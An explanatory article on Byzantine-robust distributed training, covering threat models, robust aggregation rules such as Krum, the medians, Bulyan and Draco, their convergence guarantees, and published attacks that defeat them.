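# Byzantine robustness in distributed training: why minimisation is well understood and what remains open

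## Training one model on machines that cannot all be trusted

Byzantine-robust distributed training is the area of machine learning theory about training one model on many computers when some of them may send wrong or malicious messages. The aim is to train a model about as good as the one the well-behaved computers could have trained by themselves. The field dates from 2017. Its name and worst-case assumptions come from work on fault-tolerant computing in the early 1980s, and most of its mathematics comes from optimisation.

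### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which the theory treats as a vector x. A loss function measures the model's error on a set of examples, and training is a search for an x that makes the loss small. One machine is far too slow to train a large model. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta used about 16,000 GPUs for its language model Llama 3 405B. Other training runs use many machines because the data is held in many places. Hospitals, companies and phone owners may not want to hand over their records, so the computation has to run where the data is.

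The standard method is data-parallel stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. A central server keeps the current parameters, and n machines, the workers, each have a share of the data. One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker.
2. Worker i draws a few examples at random from its own data and computes gᵢ, the gradient of the loss on those examples. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
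3. Worker i sends gᵢ to the server.
4. The server averages the n vectors and takes a small step the opposite way: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n, where γ is the step size.

Averaging works well when every machine is honest. Each gᵢ is a noisy estimate because it is computed from only a few examples, and the mean of n independent estimates has 1/n of the variance of a single one.

### The Byzantine worker

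The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the algorithm, but the traitors "may do anything they wish". The story represents computer systems in which a broken component sends conflicting information to different parts of the system. The paper covers both random malfunction and "malicious intelligence".

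In the Byzantine generals problem with unsigned messages, the generals can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal, because a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. Distributed training with a server is different because each worker sends a single vector to the server, which the theory normally assumes is reliable, and the server sends the same model to every worker. The theory borrows from the generals problem the idea of a participant that can behave in any way.

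A Byzantine worker is a machine that may send any message, for any reason. The tutorial *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning* (Pinot and Gupta, 2023) lists software bugs, hardware errors, poisoned or irrelevant data, and hacked machines as causes. One kind of hardware error is silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result and raises no error. The training program treats the result as valid, and it passes through the gradients into the model. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to such faults, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Earlier detection methods needed too much computation or were not accurate enough, so *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, by Lei, Zheng and colleagues, draws on 35 million GPU-hours and presents AEGIS, a system that looks for such faults during training.

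The formal threat model is harsher than any of this. Of the n workers, at most f are Byzantine, and the server knows f but not which workers are Byzantine. The Byzantine workers know everything, including the server's rule for combining vectors and the vectors that the honest workers are sending in the same round, and they can coordinate their messages. The only restriction on them is that f must be less than n/2.

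It is easy to see why the concession is necessary. Suppose half of the workers report gradients of a loss whose minimum lies at the point a, while the other half report, just as consistently, gradients of a loss whose minimum lies at −a. One half is lying, and no message reveals which. Whatever point the server settles on is at least ‖a‖ away from one of the two minima, and the liars can make ‖a‖ as large as they please. So once f reaches n/2 no level of accuracy is achievable in general, a limit that *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) takes as its starting point, like most recent work. (When honest workers hold different data, the limit can be lower still.)

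It is probably not sensible to plan for an all-knowing conspiracy if hardware faults are the only concern. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had pulled from service for silent corruption, and ran each in step with a healthy one. Single values inside the computation were sometimes wrong by enormous factors, but the error in the whole gradient never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's length on any machine. That is far from the worst case, though some of the same machines produced sudden jumps in the loss during fine-tuning, and in a few cases these ruined the model. In the doctoral thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, Malinovskii (2026) argues that assuming an all-knowing adversary makes the guarantees too pessimistic, and leaves more realistic attackers to future work.

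The harsh model is useful because a guarantee proved against it needs no theory of how machines fail or what attackers know. Lamport and colleagues had already noted that protection can use fewer resources only if we make assumptions about the type of failure, and that these assumptions cannot be made safely where reliability matters enough.

### One worker is enough

Ordinary averaging does not survive even f = 1. Let the honest workers send g₁, …, gₙ₋₁, and let the last worker want the average to equal some vector U of its own choosing. It sends

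gₙ = nU − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁).

The n vectors now add up to nU, so their average is U. For example, with four workers and a one-parameter model, suppose the honest gradients are 2, 3 and 4 and the attacker wants the average to be −5. It sends 4 · (−5) − 9 = −29, and the average is (9 − 29)/4 = −5. The server then increases the parameter, although every honest gradient would have decreased it.

The attacker can make the server step exactly to any model z in one round by choosing U = (xₜ − z)/γ.

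Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule that adds up the workers' vectors with fixed non-zero weights, so choosing different non-zero weights does not solve the problem. Giving the bad worker a weight of zero would, but the server would need to know which worker is bad.

An attacker must know the other vectors to move the average to an exact target, but one huge number is enough to ruin the average, and a faulty chip can produce one. Many training runs store gradients in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight exponent bits. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple formula for the effect of a fault that flips one of these bits. If exponent bit j changes from 0 to 1 and the result is still finite, the number is multiplied by 2 to the power 2ʲ. For the top bit, j = 7, the factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3 ×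 10³⁸.

The classical defence in fault-tolerant computing is to have several processors compute the same thing and take a majority vote. Pinot and Gupta point out that this could work in distributed training if all workers used the same data and computed exact gradients, because the honest ones would send identical vectors. Blanchard and colleagues considered making every machine process the same examples but rejected it, because the extra computation and communication would cancel the benefit of distributing the job. When workers draw different examples, two honest workers will almost never send the same vector, so the server cannot rely on a majority vote. Robust aggregation rules, which replace the average, try to limit the influence of any small group of workers while tolerating differences between the honest ones.

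### What the training is supposed to achieve

Write ℓᵢ(x) for the loss of the model x on worker i's data. Ordinary distributed training minimises the mean of all n of these. With Byzantine workers present, the goal becomes the honest average loss,

ℓ(x) = (1/(n − f)) · Σ ℓᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over the n − f honest workers only. If f = 0 this is the usual goal again.

There is hardly an alternative to leaving Byzantine workers out of the goal. The basic reason, given in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026), is that the data on a Byzantine worker may itself be unreliable or adversarial. If the goal included that data, an attacker could follow the protocol exactly and still put the minimum wherever it wanted by making up examples. A Byzantine worker also need not have a meaningful loss, since the vectors it sends may not be gradients of any function. The drawback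 is that the goal can exclude good data, since a hospital with a faulty machine may hold accurate records that nobody else has.

The server cannot compute the honest average loss ℓ, because it does not know which workers are honest. Researchers instead use ℓ in proofs to judge algorithms. An algorithm is good if it makes ℓ small no matter which f workers are Byzantine.

The loss being minimised is measured on training data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) observes that theorists have studied how the model performs on new data less than they have studied training loss.

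### Four assumptions

Proofs need assumptions about the shape of the loss and the quality of the honest gradients, and four such assumptions are common.

The loss is smooth, with constant L, if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖∇ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

It is strongly convex, with constant μ > 0, if it curves upward everywhere at least as steeply as a bowl of curvature μ:

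ℓ(x) ≥ ℓ(y) + ⟨∇ℓ(y), x − y⟩ + (μ/2)‖x − y‖².

It satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition if the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its lowest value ℓ*:

‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(ℓ(x) − ℓ*).

And the honest workers have noise σ² if random sampling of examples leaves each gradient correct on average, with an expected squared error of at most σ²:

E‖gᵢ − ∇ℓᵢ(x)‖² ≤ σ².

Smoothness ensures that a small enough step against the gradient does not increase the loss, because the slope cannot change much along the way. The condition number, L/μ, measures how stretched the bowl-shaped loss is, and plain gradient descent needs a number of steps roughly proportional to it. For ℓ(x, y) = 50x² + ½y², the curvature is 100 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction, so L/μ = 100.

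Strong convexity implies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, with the same μ, but the reverse fails. The function ℓ(x, y) = ½x² is a valley with a flat floor. It has a whole line of minima, which strong convexity forbids, and still satisfies the condition with μ = 1. The weaker assumption is popular because models with very many parameters often have many equally good solutions. (Some texts blur the two: Pinot and Gupta's tutorial puts the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality under the heading of strong convexity.)

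Noise also makes false vectors harder to detect, because it spreads out the honest ones. Larger batches help, since averaging over m examples divides the variance by m, but each gradient then takes m times as much computation.

### The form of a guarantee

Without Byzantine workers, and for a smooth loss that satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the gap ℓ(x) − ℓ* after T rounds of SGD with n workers is of order (L/μ) · σ²/(nT). Doubling the number of rounds or workers halves this error, and enough rounds make it arbitrarily small.

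With Byzantine workers the typical guarantee has two parts:

error after T rounds ≤ (a term that shrinks as T grows) + (an error floor).

The floor is the error that remains however long training runs. A toy calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose an honest step would remove a fraction q of the remaining error, while the Byzantine workers can put back at most c in each round. If aₜ is the error after t rounds, then aₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − q)aₜ + c, and repeating this T times gives

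a_T ≤ (1 − q)ᵀ · a₀ + c/q.

With a₀ = 10, q = 0.1 and c = 0.02, the first term is below 0.0003 after 100 rounds. The second term stays at 0.2 however long training continues, so more training no longer helps. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, prove a bound of this shape for gradient descent on strongly convex losses. They call the first term the optimisation error and the second the asymptotic error.

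The first term shrinks at a rate that depends on the assumptions. For robust versions of SGD, Ruan and colleagues obtain a rate of 1/T under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition and 1/√T for losses that are merely smooth. The second result is also weaker, because it bounds only the average squared length of the gradient over the run. This means that training reaches points where the loss is nearly flat, which may be far from the lowest point.

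The floor in their analysis of plain robust SGD comes from the noise σ² and the differences between honest workers' data, both of which make false vectors harder to tell from honest ones. They also construct problems on which the method, using an aggregation rule that errs as badly as their definition of robustness permits, cannot get below a floor of the same order. A sharper proof therefore cannot remove the floor for the class of rules that meet the definition. Much of the work since 2017 has tried to find out which parts of the floor a better algorithm can remove.

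Nearly all of this theory concerns minimising a loss. Some training problems have other forms, such as min-max problems and variational inequalities. In a min-max problem, training adjusts one set of parameters to lower a quantity and another set to raise it. A variational inequality is the more general problem of finding a point where a given vector field is zero.

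## Replacing the average with a robust rule, 2017–2018

The first robust methods changed only the last step of a training round, replacing the server's average with a robust aggregation rule. The best-known rules were proposed for distributed training between March 2017 and March 2018, and several came from robust statistics, which had dealt with outliers for decades.

### Seven workers, two of them Byzantine

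A small example is enough to compare the rules. Seven workers train a model with two parameters. The five honest ones send

(1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 5), (4, 4), (5, 4),

and their average is (3, 4). The two Byzantine workers send (−14, −17) and (−15, −17). All seven vectors add up to (−14, −14), so the ordinary average is (−2, −2), and the server would step in nearly the opposite direction to the one the honest workers want.

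The simplest repair is to treat each coordinate separately. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two such rules. The coordinate-wise median sorts the n values in each coordinate and takes the middle one. The first coordinates here are −15, −14, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so their median is 2. The second are −17, −17, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, so their median is 4. The result is (2, 4), a vector that no worker sent. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest, which gives (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 and (3 + 4 + 4)/3 ≈ 3.67.

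Both rules work because, if f is less than n/2, the median always lies between two honest values, and so does any Byzantine value left after trimming.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, used the geometric median instead. This is the point y that minimises the sum of the distances ‖y − gᵢ‖ to the received vectors. With squared distances the answer would be the ordinary average, where a vector pulls harder the further away it is. Without the squares every vector pulls equally hard, however far away it is. There is no general formula for the geometric median in two or more dimensions, but a classical iteration, Weiszfeld's algorithm, approximates it:

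1. Start with y at the ordinary average.
2. Give each vector gᵢ the weight 1/‖y − gᵢ‖, so that distant vectors count for less.
3. Move y to the weighted average of the vectors, and repeat from step 2 until y barely moves.

Programs usually add a tiny constant to the distances in case y lands exactly on one of the vectors. In the example, y moves from (−2, −2) to (0.45, 1.08), then to (1.63, 2.63), and slowly converges to (2, 3), which is one worker's vector.

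The full method of Chen, Su and Xu splits the workers into k equal groups, averages the gradients within each group, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. This is the ordinary average when there is one group and the plain geometric median when there are n. A single Byzantine worker can corrupt its group's average, so k must be more than 2f. The seven workers in the example can be split equally only into one group or seven, so each worker has to be its own group.

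Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, picks one of the received vectors. Two colluding workers can defeat a simpler rule that picks the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose one of them sends (−57, −80) and the other sends (−7, −10), which makes the average of all seven vectors (−7, −10). The average minimises the total squared distance, so the server picks the second attacker's vector.

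A safer idea is to look for the n − f vectors that lie closest together, but there are far too many subsets to check. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, there are about 17 trillion. Krum is a cheap compromise:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. Score each vector by adding up its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. Output the vector with the lowest score.

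With n = 7 and f = 2, Krum scores each vector on its three nearest neighbours. The vector (4, 4) has squared distances 1, 2 and 5 to its nearest three, so its score is 8. The honest vectors, in the order listed above, score 16, 12, 12, 8 and 16. The two Byzantine vectors score 1,323 and 1,387. They are close to each other, but each one's score also includes squared distances to two honest vectors, which are far away. Krum outputs (4, 4), and it would do the same against the colluding pair.

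| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest average (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (−2, −2) | 7.81 |
| Geometric median | (2, 3) | 1.41 |
| Trimmed mean | (2, 3.67) | 1.05 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 4) | 1 |
| Krum | (4, 4) | 1 |

The four robust rules do about equally well here, but their errors have different causes. The attackers still pull the two medians and the trimmed mean a little towards themselves. Krum discards four good vectors and keeps the noise in the one it selects. MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, so it discards fewer good ones. With m = 5 it would return exactly (3, 4).

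Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum for this reason, although the theory took longer to develop. Blanchard and colleagues proved a result for a slower version that reruns Krum m times, but left the one-pass version open. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved a robustness property for a close variant. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues present what they describe as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, under the now-standard definition.

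### What the first proofs require

The proofs for all these rules assumed that honest workers draw their examples from the same source. Every honest gradient is then an estimate of the same true gradient, and only chance separates one from another. That makes it reasonable to distrust a vector that lies far from the rest. (It is much less reasonable when honest workers hold different data, a case that researchers took up later.)

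The argument for Krum must cover the case where the rule picks a Byzantine vector. Krum picks such a vector only if its score is no higher than any honest vector's. An honest vector has n − f − 2 neighbours, which leaves f + 1 vectors outside its neighbourhood, and at least one of those must be honest. So even the Byzantine neighbours of an honest vector are no further from it than some other honest vector is. Distances between honest vectors therefore bound the error, whichever vector Krum picks.

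The resulting theorem needs n > 2f + 2 and an accurate enough gradient:

η · σ < ‖∇ℓ(x)‖, where η² = 2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)]/(n − 2f − 2)).

Under this condition, Krum's expected output makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the true gradient, so a small step against that output lowers the loss on average. The condition is demanding. In the example, n = 7 and f = 2, which makes η about 7.3. The honest vectors have a spread of about 1.5, so the gradient would have to be longer than about 11. Its length is only about 5, so the theorem does not cover the example, even though Krum does well on it.

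Larger batches help by reducing σ. Adding workers does not help, because η grows in proportion to n if f stays a fixed share of n. The guarantee therefore gets worse as the cluster grows, even though ordinary averaging among honest workers gets better. Near a minimum the gradient shrinks, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proved, even for non-convex losses, that training reaches a region where the gradient is no longer than about ησ. They left open whether η could be reduced and whether the requirement n > 2f + 2 was necessary. The requirement proved unnecessary, since *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) count one more neighbour per vector and tolerate any f below n/2.

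The geometric median has a cleaner bound. If at least a fraction 1 − α of the vectors lie within distance r of some point, with α below ½, then the geometric median lies within

2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) · r

of that point. In the example α = 2/7, and all the honest vectors lie within 2 of their average, so the geometric median cannot be more than about 6.7 away. It is actually 1.41 away. The factor grows without limit as α approaches one half, because two nearly equal camps leave little to choose between.

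Chen, Su and Xu used this bound to derive a guarantee for strongly convex losses and any f up to slightly below n/2. If each worker has s examples, then after a number of rounds proportional to log(ns), the trained parameters are within order √(df/(ns)) of the best ones. Without Byzantine workers the best achievable error is of order √(d/(ns)), so the guaranteed error is larger by a factor of √f. They suspected that a better algorithm or proof might remove this factor.

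In Chen, Su and Xu's setting, each worker reuses a fixed set of examples in every round, so the current model depends on the same random data as the next gradients, and also on everything the attackers have done so far. A proof therefore cannot treat the noise in each round as independent of earlier rounds. Chen, Su and Xu solved this by showing that the aggregated gradient is close to the true one at all parameter values at once, so the result holds wherever the attackers steer the model. Blanchard and colleagues had avoided the problem by assuming new random examples in every round.

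### How much accuracy robustness costs

A server that always outputs zero is perfectly robust and learns nothing, as Yin and colleagues pointed out. They wanted to know the best accuracy that a robust method can achieve with a given amount of data. For strongly convex losses, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the dimension, the distance between the trained parameters and the best ones is at most of order

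- (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) for the trimmed mean
- (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s for the coordinate-wise median

The term 1/√(ns) is the error that would remain if every worker were honest and the method used all ns examples. The term (f/n)/√s is the error the Byzantine workers add. Chance alone puts a single worker's gradient off by about 1/√s, so an attacker can lie by that much without standing out, and attackers make up a fraction f/n of the workers. The 1/s term arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. It shrinks as each worker averages over more examples, because this makes the worker's gradient less skewed.

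With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples per worker, the three terms are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the choice of rule hardly matters. With only 25 examples per worker, they are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, so the median's extra term is the largest. However, the trimmed mean needs an upper bound on f, and its proof assumes that extreme gradient values are very rare. The median doesn't require knowing f, and its proof assumes only bounded variance and skewness.

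Yin and colleagues showed that no method can do better than the first two terms, using the problem of estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution, a simple special case of training. The trimmed mean is therefore optimal in its dependence on f, n and s. The damage term for the geometric median of group averages is of order √(f/n)/√s, which is ten times larger than the trimmed mean's when 1% of the workers are Byzantine.

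The dependence on dimension is much less satisfactory. The theorem for the median requires √(d/(n − f)), times a logarithmic factor, to be below ½, so there must be more honest workers than the model has parameters. No large neural network comes close to satisfying this. The trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound contains a factor of d. At least some of this dependence on d is inherent to coordinate-wise rules. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that if we assume only that the noise has bounded variance in every direction, these rules must err by √d times more than the best estimators. They can be slightly wrong in every coordinate at once, and the errors add up.

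In practice the rules did better than such bounds suggest. Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 40 workers. Two of the workers had false labels, with each digit y replaced by 9 − y, but otherwise followed the protocol. With these two workers included, the accuracy of averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. The attack was mild, since the two workers neither coordinated their messages nor looked at anyone else's.

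### One bad coordinate among a million

Distance-based rules such as Krum have the opposite weakness. In high dimension, they can accept a vector that is close to the honest ones overall but badly wrong in one coordinate, as El Mhamdi and colleagues described in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018).

In a model with a million parameters, where honest gradients have independent noise of size 1 in each coordinate, two honest vectors are about √2,000,000 ≈ 1,414 apart, because a million small differences add up. If an attacker sends the true gradient with 900 added to one coordinate, its distance from an honest vector is about √(1,000,000 + 810,000) ≈ 1,345. The false vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another, so Krum selects it, and the server moves one parameter by 900 times the normal noise. When the loss has many valleys, a push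 this large may be enough to send training towards a useless model, and a proof that the gradient eventually becomes small does not rule this out.

Their remedy, Bulyan, combines both kinds of rule:

1. Run Krum (or another robust rule) on the received vectors, move the vector it picks to a shortlist, and repeat with the remaining vectors until the shortlist holds n − 2f of them.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the shortlisted values and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

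Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, which ensures that the shortlist holds at least 2f + 3 vectors. At most f of these are Byzantine, so the median in every coordinate lies between honest values. The second step therefore discards an isolated error of 900. The first step removes vectors that are far from the others overall, a check that a purely coordinate-wise rule lacks.

According to its proof, Bulyan limits how far an attacker can shift any one coordinate to the order of σ/√d, down from the order of σ, the noise of the whole vector. The proof assumes that the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates, so the bound is less useful when a few coordinates carry most of it. Bulyan also requires that fewer than a quarter of the workers be Byzantine. With f = 2 it needs 11 workers, so it cannot run on the seven-worker example.

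### Computing costs and the rival approach

The server's work grows in proportion to d under all of these rules, which matters when d is in the billions. The rules differ more in how the work grows with n.

| Rule | Workers needed | Server's work per round, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Average | tolerates no Byzantine worker | nd |
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean | more than 2f | nd, or nd log n with full sorting |
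| Geometric median | slightly more than 2f | nd per iteration |
| Krum | more than 2f + 2 | n²(d + log n) |
| Bulyan | at least 4f + 3 | n²d |

Krum and Bulyan take time quadratic in n because they compare every pair of vectors. With 100 workers, that means 4,950 comparisons, or roughly 50 times the work of averaging. Krum and the medians also give up some of the benefit of having many honest workers. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, recovered most of that benefit with multi-Bulyan, which averages over more vectors and trains at about (n − f)/n of the speed of plain averaging.

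To reduce communication, which grows with the number of rounds, Yin and colleagues also studied a method with a single round. Each worker trains its own model to the end, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the finished models. They proved that this method has the same error rate as the median of gradients, but only for quadratic losses.

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used redundant computation instead of robust statistics. Several workers computed each gradient, so that the server could correct false answers as error-correcting codes repair a damaged message. In the simpler of its two schemes, the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1, and everyone in a group computes the same gradients and sends their sum. At most f members of any group are Byzantine, so at least f + 1 send the same correct sum, and the server accepts it by majority vote. The server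 then adds the accepted sums from all the groups.

The group scheme works only if 2f + 1 divides n. The second scheme arranges the n gradients in a circle and assigns each worker 2f + 1 consecutive ones. With seven workers and f = 2, each worker computes five of the seven gradients. Each worker sends a weighted combination of its gradients, and the server uses a Fourier-based calculation to find the false messages.

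Draco recovers the exact sum of the gradients, so training produces the same model as it would without attackers, and any existing convergence proof applies unchanged. Byzantine workers cause no error floor, and the method needs no condition on the noise or assumption about the shape of the loss. However, each gradient has to be computed at least 2f + 1 times, and Chen, Wang and colleagues proved that no scheme with exact recovery can use fewer. If f is close to n/2, every worker has to compute nearly all the gradients.

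For small f this can still be worthwhile. When 45 workers trained the image network ResNet-152 with f = 5, one round took about 30 seconds with plain averaging, 68 with Draco's group scheme and 254 with the geometric median. Computing the gradients took about 21 seconds with Draco and less than 2 with the other methods, but the server then needed 212 seconds to compute the geometric median. In another test, on the image set CIFAR-10, Draco reached 90% accuracy and the geometric median never did. These comparisons somewhat favour Draco, because the only other robust rule tested was the geometric median, which requires iteration, while coordinate-wise rules do not.

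Draco's more serious limitation is access to data. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, from 2021, observes that coding methods generally assume that all workers have the same dataset. That assumption is natural inside one company's data centre, but it excludes hospitals or phone owners who keep their records private. Of the two approaches, only robust aggregation was available to them.

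### A good rule at every step

By 2018 the robust-aggregation papers shared an approach. They looked for a rule whose output is close enough to the true gradient, applied it afresh in every round, and left the rest of SGD unchanged. Bulyan took the same approach but set a stricter requirement for the rule.

The proofs encouraged this view. The convergence proof for Krum relies on only one property of the rule, that its output at each step points roughly along the gradient and is not too large or erratic. Any other rule with that property could take its place. Chen, Su and Xu likewise proved a general lemma that gradient descent on a strongly convex loss ends up near the minimum whenever each gradient estimate is accurate enough. They even allowed a different set of workers to be Byzantine in every round, in which case a worker's past behaviour is of little use in deciding whether to trust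 it now.

One method from this period, *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), did use past gradients. The server adds up each worker's gradients over the whole run and excludes workers whose totals stray too far from the others. The method tolerates any f below n/2 and matches the data requirements of ordinary SGD as the share of Byzantine workers goes to zero, but the proof covers only convex losses.

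## Small persistent attacks and the need for memory, 2019–2022

Early in 2019, two groups of researchers defeated the leading aggregation rules with false vectors that look much like honest ones. The rules limit the damage attackers can do in a single round, but training takes thousands of rounds, and small errors that are always in the same direction add up.

### Hiding among the honest vectors

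Designers of the early rules expected an attacker to send something far from the honest vectors. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, worked out how far an attacker can shift every coordinate without standing out:

1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate across the workers. The attacker can do this from the data of the f workers it controls, without seeing anyone else's messages.
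2. Compute s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f, the number of honest workers the attacker needs on its side for a majority.
3. Assuming a normal distribution, find the largest z for which about s honest values should still lie more than z standard deviations above the mean.
4. Let all f workers send the mean plus z standard deviations in every coordinate.

If s honest values lie beyond the attacker's value, the attacker's value falls in the middle of the sorted list and becomes the median. With 50 workers, 24 of them corrupted, s is 2, and Baruch and colleagues get z = 1.75, where z is the attacker's distance from the honest mean in standard deviations. That is slightly too large, because their formula counts all 50 workers instead of the 26 honest ones. Two values out of 26 correspond to a z of about 1.4.

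Krum is even easier to defeat. Suppose the honest noise is independent across the d coordinates, with standard deviation 1 in each. The squared distance between two honest vectors is then about 2d. A vector shifted from the honest mean by one standard deviation in every coordinate is also at a squared distance of about 2d from each honest vector, so it is no more of an outlier than they are. But the attackers all send this same vector, so the distance between their vectors is zero. With 51 workers, 10 of them corrupted, Krum scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. An honest vector scores about 39 · 2d = 78d, while a false one scores about 30 · 2d = 60d, so Krum selects a false one.

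Baruch and colleagues ran experiments with 51 workers, which sent locally trained parameters instead of gradients. Without an attack, a small image network with about a million parameters reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was modest even in 2019. The table shows the drops in accuracy they reported when about 20% of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. These drops must be relative to the clean accuracy, because an accuracy of 59.6% cannot fall by 66 percentage points.

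| Rule | Reported drop | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean (a variant) | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

Plain averaging did best, because if a fifth of the workers shift by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. The robust rules discard honest vectors that would have diluted the false ones. With 10 corrupted workers out of 51, Bulyan averages only 11 values in each coordinate, and up to 10 of them can come from attackers. Going back to averaging is not a solution, since one huge vector still ruins it.

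The same method can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger the attacker chooses. Baruch and colleagues trained a model to put any image with a bright 5 × 5 square in its corner into class 0, while keeping every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. With 12 corrupted workers and Krum on the server, the CIFAR-10 model gave the attacker's label to 95.1% of marked images and still classified 52.5% of ordinary images correctly. With plain averaging instead of Krum, the trigger worked on only 7.3% of marked images.

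### Turning the update around

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, started from a gap in the guarantees. Most proofs bounded the distance between the aggregated vector and the true gradient. For the loss to fall, however, the direction matters. The expected aggregate must have a non-negative inner product with the gradient:

⟨∇ℓ(x), E[aggregate]⟩ ≥ 0.

Near a minimum, the gradient shrinks but the noise stays the same. The permitted distance between the aggregate and the gradient depends on the noise, so it doesn't shrink either, and an aggregate within that distance can point in the opposite direction to the gradient. In the inner product manipulation attack, every Byzantine worker sends −ε times the average honest gradient, for some positive ε.

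Against the coordinate-wise median, a large ε works well. For example, if the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, their mean is 0.1. Adding two false values, −4 and −2, makes the median −0.1, which has the wrong sign, because both false values lie below all the honest ones and the median becomes the smallest honest value. Xie and colleagues proved that when n = 2f + 1, such an attack succeeds once every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than that coordinate's standard deviation divided by √f. Training that approaches a minimum eventually meets this condition.

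The attack needs a small ε to work against Krum. In one example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. With n = 9 and f = 3, Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then outputs the value with the lowest score. Each attacker's value scores 0 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.0244, while the best honest value, 0, scores 0.0304. Krum therefore outputs −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

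Xie and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of which 12 were Byzantine in the tests against the median and 11 in those against Krum. They began the attack after training had made some progress. The median failed for every positive ε they tried, and training stalled even when the attackers sent only zeros. Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood ε = 10. Krum's success at ε = 10 explains why earlier tests had looked reassuring. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against a long vector in the opposite direction, which it easily rejects. Yin and colleagues had tested attackers that used false labels, which probably produced errors on both sides of the honest values.

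*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes "a little is enough" and inner product manipulation as one formula, in which every Byzantine worker sends the estimated honest mean plus ζ times an attack vector. The attack vector is the negative of the coordinate-wise standard deviation for "a little is enough" and the negative of the mean for inner product manipulation. With ζ = 1.1, Byzantine workers using inner product manipulation send −0.1 times the mean.

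Neither attack contradicts the earlier proofs. The theorem for Krum, for example, requires the gradient to be large relative to the noise. It remained unclear whether a more sophisticated rule could do better under the same conditions.

### Why no rule can solve this alone

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that it could not if the method ignores which worker sent which vector. They call a method permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when we shuffle the vectors among the workers, with a different shuffle in each round. Formally, let gᵢ,ᵣ be worker i's vector in round r. The output must stay the same for any permutations π₁, …, π_T when we replace each gᵢ,ᵣ with the vector that worker πᵣ(i) sent in round r.

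SGD with the medians, the trimmed mean, Krum or Bulyan has this invariance. A server that keeps a running average of its aggregated vectors has it too, because shuffling the workers doesn't change those vectors. An algorithm must keep a memory of individual workers to break the invariance.

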